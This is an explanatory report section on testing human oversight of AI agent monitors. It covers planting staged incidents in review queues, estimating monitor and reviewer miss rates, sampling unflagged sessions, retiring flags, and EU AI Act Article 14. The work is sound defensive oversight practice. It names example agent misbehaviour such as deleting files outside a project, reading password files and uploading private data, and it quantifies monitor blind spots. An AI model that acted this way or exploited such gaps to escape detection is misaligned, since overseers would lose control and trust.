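AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, is more cautious. It recommends a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes to test the people who oversee an AI system, but only in test environments, because a planted mistake in live use could lead to a real one. In one of its examples, a system proposes an inappropriate insulin dose to test whether a doctor notices. The disadvantage of test environments is that people who know they are being tested are probably more alert than usual. Whether to plant mistakes in live use should depend on what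 happens if a reviewer misses one. Planting an old transcript in a live review queue is fine because it can't hurt anyone. A planted approval prompt is safe only if the software intercepts the command whatever the reviewer decides.

An organisation can test its reviewers alone by adding a planted transcript to their queue, or test the whole oversight process, including the monitor, by staging an incident in an agent's session. If the monitor flags 70 of 100 staged incidents and reviewers recognise 60% of those, the organisation catches 42. It also learns that the monitor missed 30 and the reviewers missed 28.

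A review team that reads 169 flags a day could add five planted cases, about the same proportion as at the airport, and would have 100 results after 20 working days. If it caught 80 of them, its true rate would be between 71% and 87%. That is precise enough to detect a serious decline in the team's overall performance. But if the team has five reviewers, each would have seen only 20 planted cases, and the airport results suggest that this is far too few to rank them.

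Some of the planted cases should look suspicious but be harmless. The airport's system couldn't measure false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would have had a perfect score. Harmless cases also make it possible to check realism, by asking people who know about the scheme to tell the planted ones from real ones. If they do better than chance, they are picking up on something other than danger, perhaps tidy file names or a missing timestamp. Past incidents with the details changed should be more realistic than transcripts written for the purpose, since METR warns that staged misbehaviour is often obvious.

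The team also has to exclude planted cases from its precision figures. If 10 of 1,000 flags are true and the team adds 30 planted ones, including them would raise measured precision from 1% to 3.9%.

### Checking what nobody flagged

Planted cases only cover misbehaviour that somebody thought of. The only direct way to see what a monitor misses in real use is to have people carefully read a random sample of unflagged items.

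Usually they will find nothing, and the *rule of three* shows how much that is worth. If a share b of unflagged sessions is bad, the chance that n random sessions are all harmless is (1 − b)ⁿ. The largest b that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, so b ≈ 3 / n

If an organisation reviews a random sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions and finds no bad ones, it can be 95% confident that less than about 0.1% of unflagged sessions are bad. That could still mean up to about 1,000 misses in a million unflagged sessions.

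| Sessions checked, none bad | Upper limit on the rate | Misses still possible in a million | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5,000 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 50,000 hours |

The limit assumes that readers recognise every bad session. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles, and there could be as many as 2,000 misses even though readers found nothing in the 3,000 sessions. Planting a few known bad sessions in the sample would give an estimate of the share that readers recognise. Even if they recognise every one, finding a single bad session among the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%.

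Checking a sample of unflagged sessions and finding no bad ones can show that a flag carries information without showing that the monitor catches most bad sessions. Suppose 5% of flagged sessions are bad, and a sample of 3,000 unflagged sessions contains no bad ones. A flagged session is then at least 50 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one, so the flag clearly carries information. But if reviewers confirmed 500 bad sessions that month and up to 1,000 more went unflagged, the monitor's detection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 100%. Showing that it was at least 90% would take a clean sample of about 54,000 sessions, or 9,000 hours of reading.

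Few organisations will pay for that, so it makes sense to sample most heavily where a miss would do the most harm. Suppose 100,000 of the million sessions could change a production database. If reviewers checked 3,000 of those and found no misses, the upper estimate for that group would be about 100 misses. The other 900,000 sessions would need a separate, smaller sample. Having another AI model read the sample first would be much cheaper, but a model that overlooks the same problems as the monitor would pass the sessions the sample is meant to find.

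### Retiring, merging or demoting a flag

No one seems to have published a tested procedure for removing flags, so this one is only a suggestion. The first step is to count the bad sessions that each rule catches and no other rule does. In the invented figures below, each flag takes ten minutes to review.

| Rule | Flags a month | True | True and caught by no other rule | Hours | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
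| Deletes files outside the project | 200 | 30 | 22 | 33 | Keep |
| Reads a password file | 1,500 | 15 | 12 | 250 | Demote |
| Uploads to an unfamiliar website | 900 | 45 | 3 | 150 | Merge |
| Session is unusually long | 2,400 | 2 | 0 | 400 | Consider retiring |

A *demoted* flag no longer goes to a person on its own. The monitor would still log every time an agent read a password file, but would alert someone only if the agent had no recorded permission. The upload rule could be *merged* with a rule about copying private data if nearly all the upload rule's true flags come from sessions that the other rule also catches. Reviewers would then get one flag per session, listing both reasons.

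One month of data isn't enough to justify retiring the rule about long sessions, even though it takes nearly half of the team's time and caught nothing by itself. The rule of three applies here too, so no unique catches among 2,400 flags is compatible with up to about three a month. At $10,000 of harm each, that is $30,000, while 400 hours of review at $60 an hour cost $24,000. If a whole year passes without a unique catch, the limit is about three a year, or $30,000, and the reviews will have cost $288,000. The organisation should then retire the rule, unless the sort of incident it might catch is far worse than the others.

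Before removing the rule permanently, the team can run it silently for a few months. The monitor keeps recording the rule's flags but leaves them out of the ordinary queue, and someone else reads a random sample. The team should also replay old incidents, especially the one that led to the rule, to check that the remaining rules still catch them. It should decide in advance what would make it restore the rule, such as one serious incident that only this rule flagged. The team can also plant test cases in the queue. If reviewers catch no more of them than before, the shorter queue has saved time but hasn't made reviewers more attentive.

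Each rule's record should include who added the rule, which incident prompted it, what it is meant to catch, every change to its threshold, and its monthly results. When someone removes a rule, the record should also include the evidence, who made the decision, and the condition for restoring the rule. This protects a manager who removes a rule on good evidence if an incident happens to follow. A renewal date would also help, because someone would have to justify keeping a rule rather than removing it.

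### What Article 14 requires

The main EU rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as remote biometric identification, so most coding agents probably fall outside it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

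Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. This is a modest demand, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still approve a dangerous command. For remote biometric identification, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum work.

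None of these rules apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the rules through an amending law published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October, only a standard on quality management had come out, and the one on human oversight was still in development.

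Article 14 doesn't require anyone to show that reviewers still respond to flags. The forced-error test in AESIA's guide would provide evidence of this, but the guide isn't binding. In Britain, the audit toolkit in the ICO's *Human review* treats the lack of a structured testing process as a risk to meaningful review. This is close to a request for evidence, though the toolkit doesn't prescribe a test. The unfinished European standard could still include a test.

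The EU already has a stricter rule for airport screeners. Those who score below a minimum on planted images must take extra training, and at many airports they can't go back to screening bags until they pass a test.
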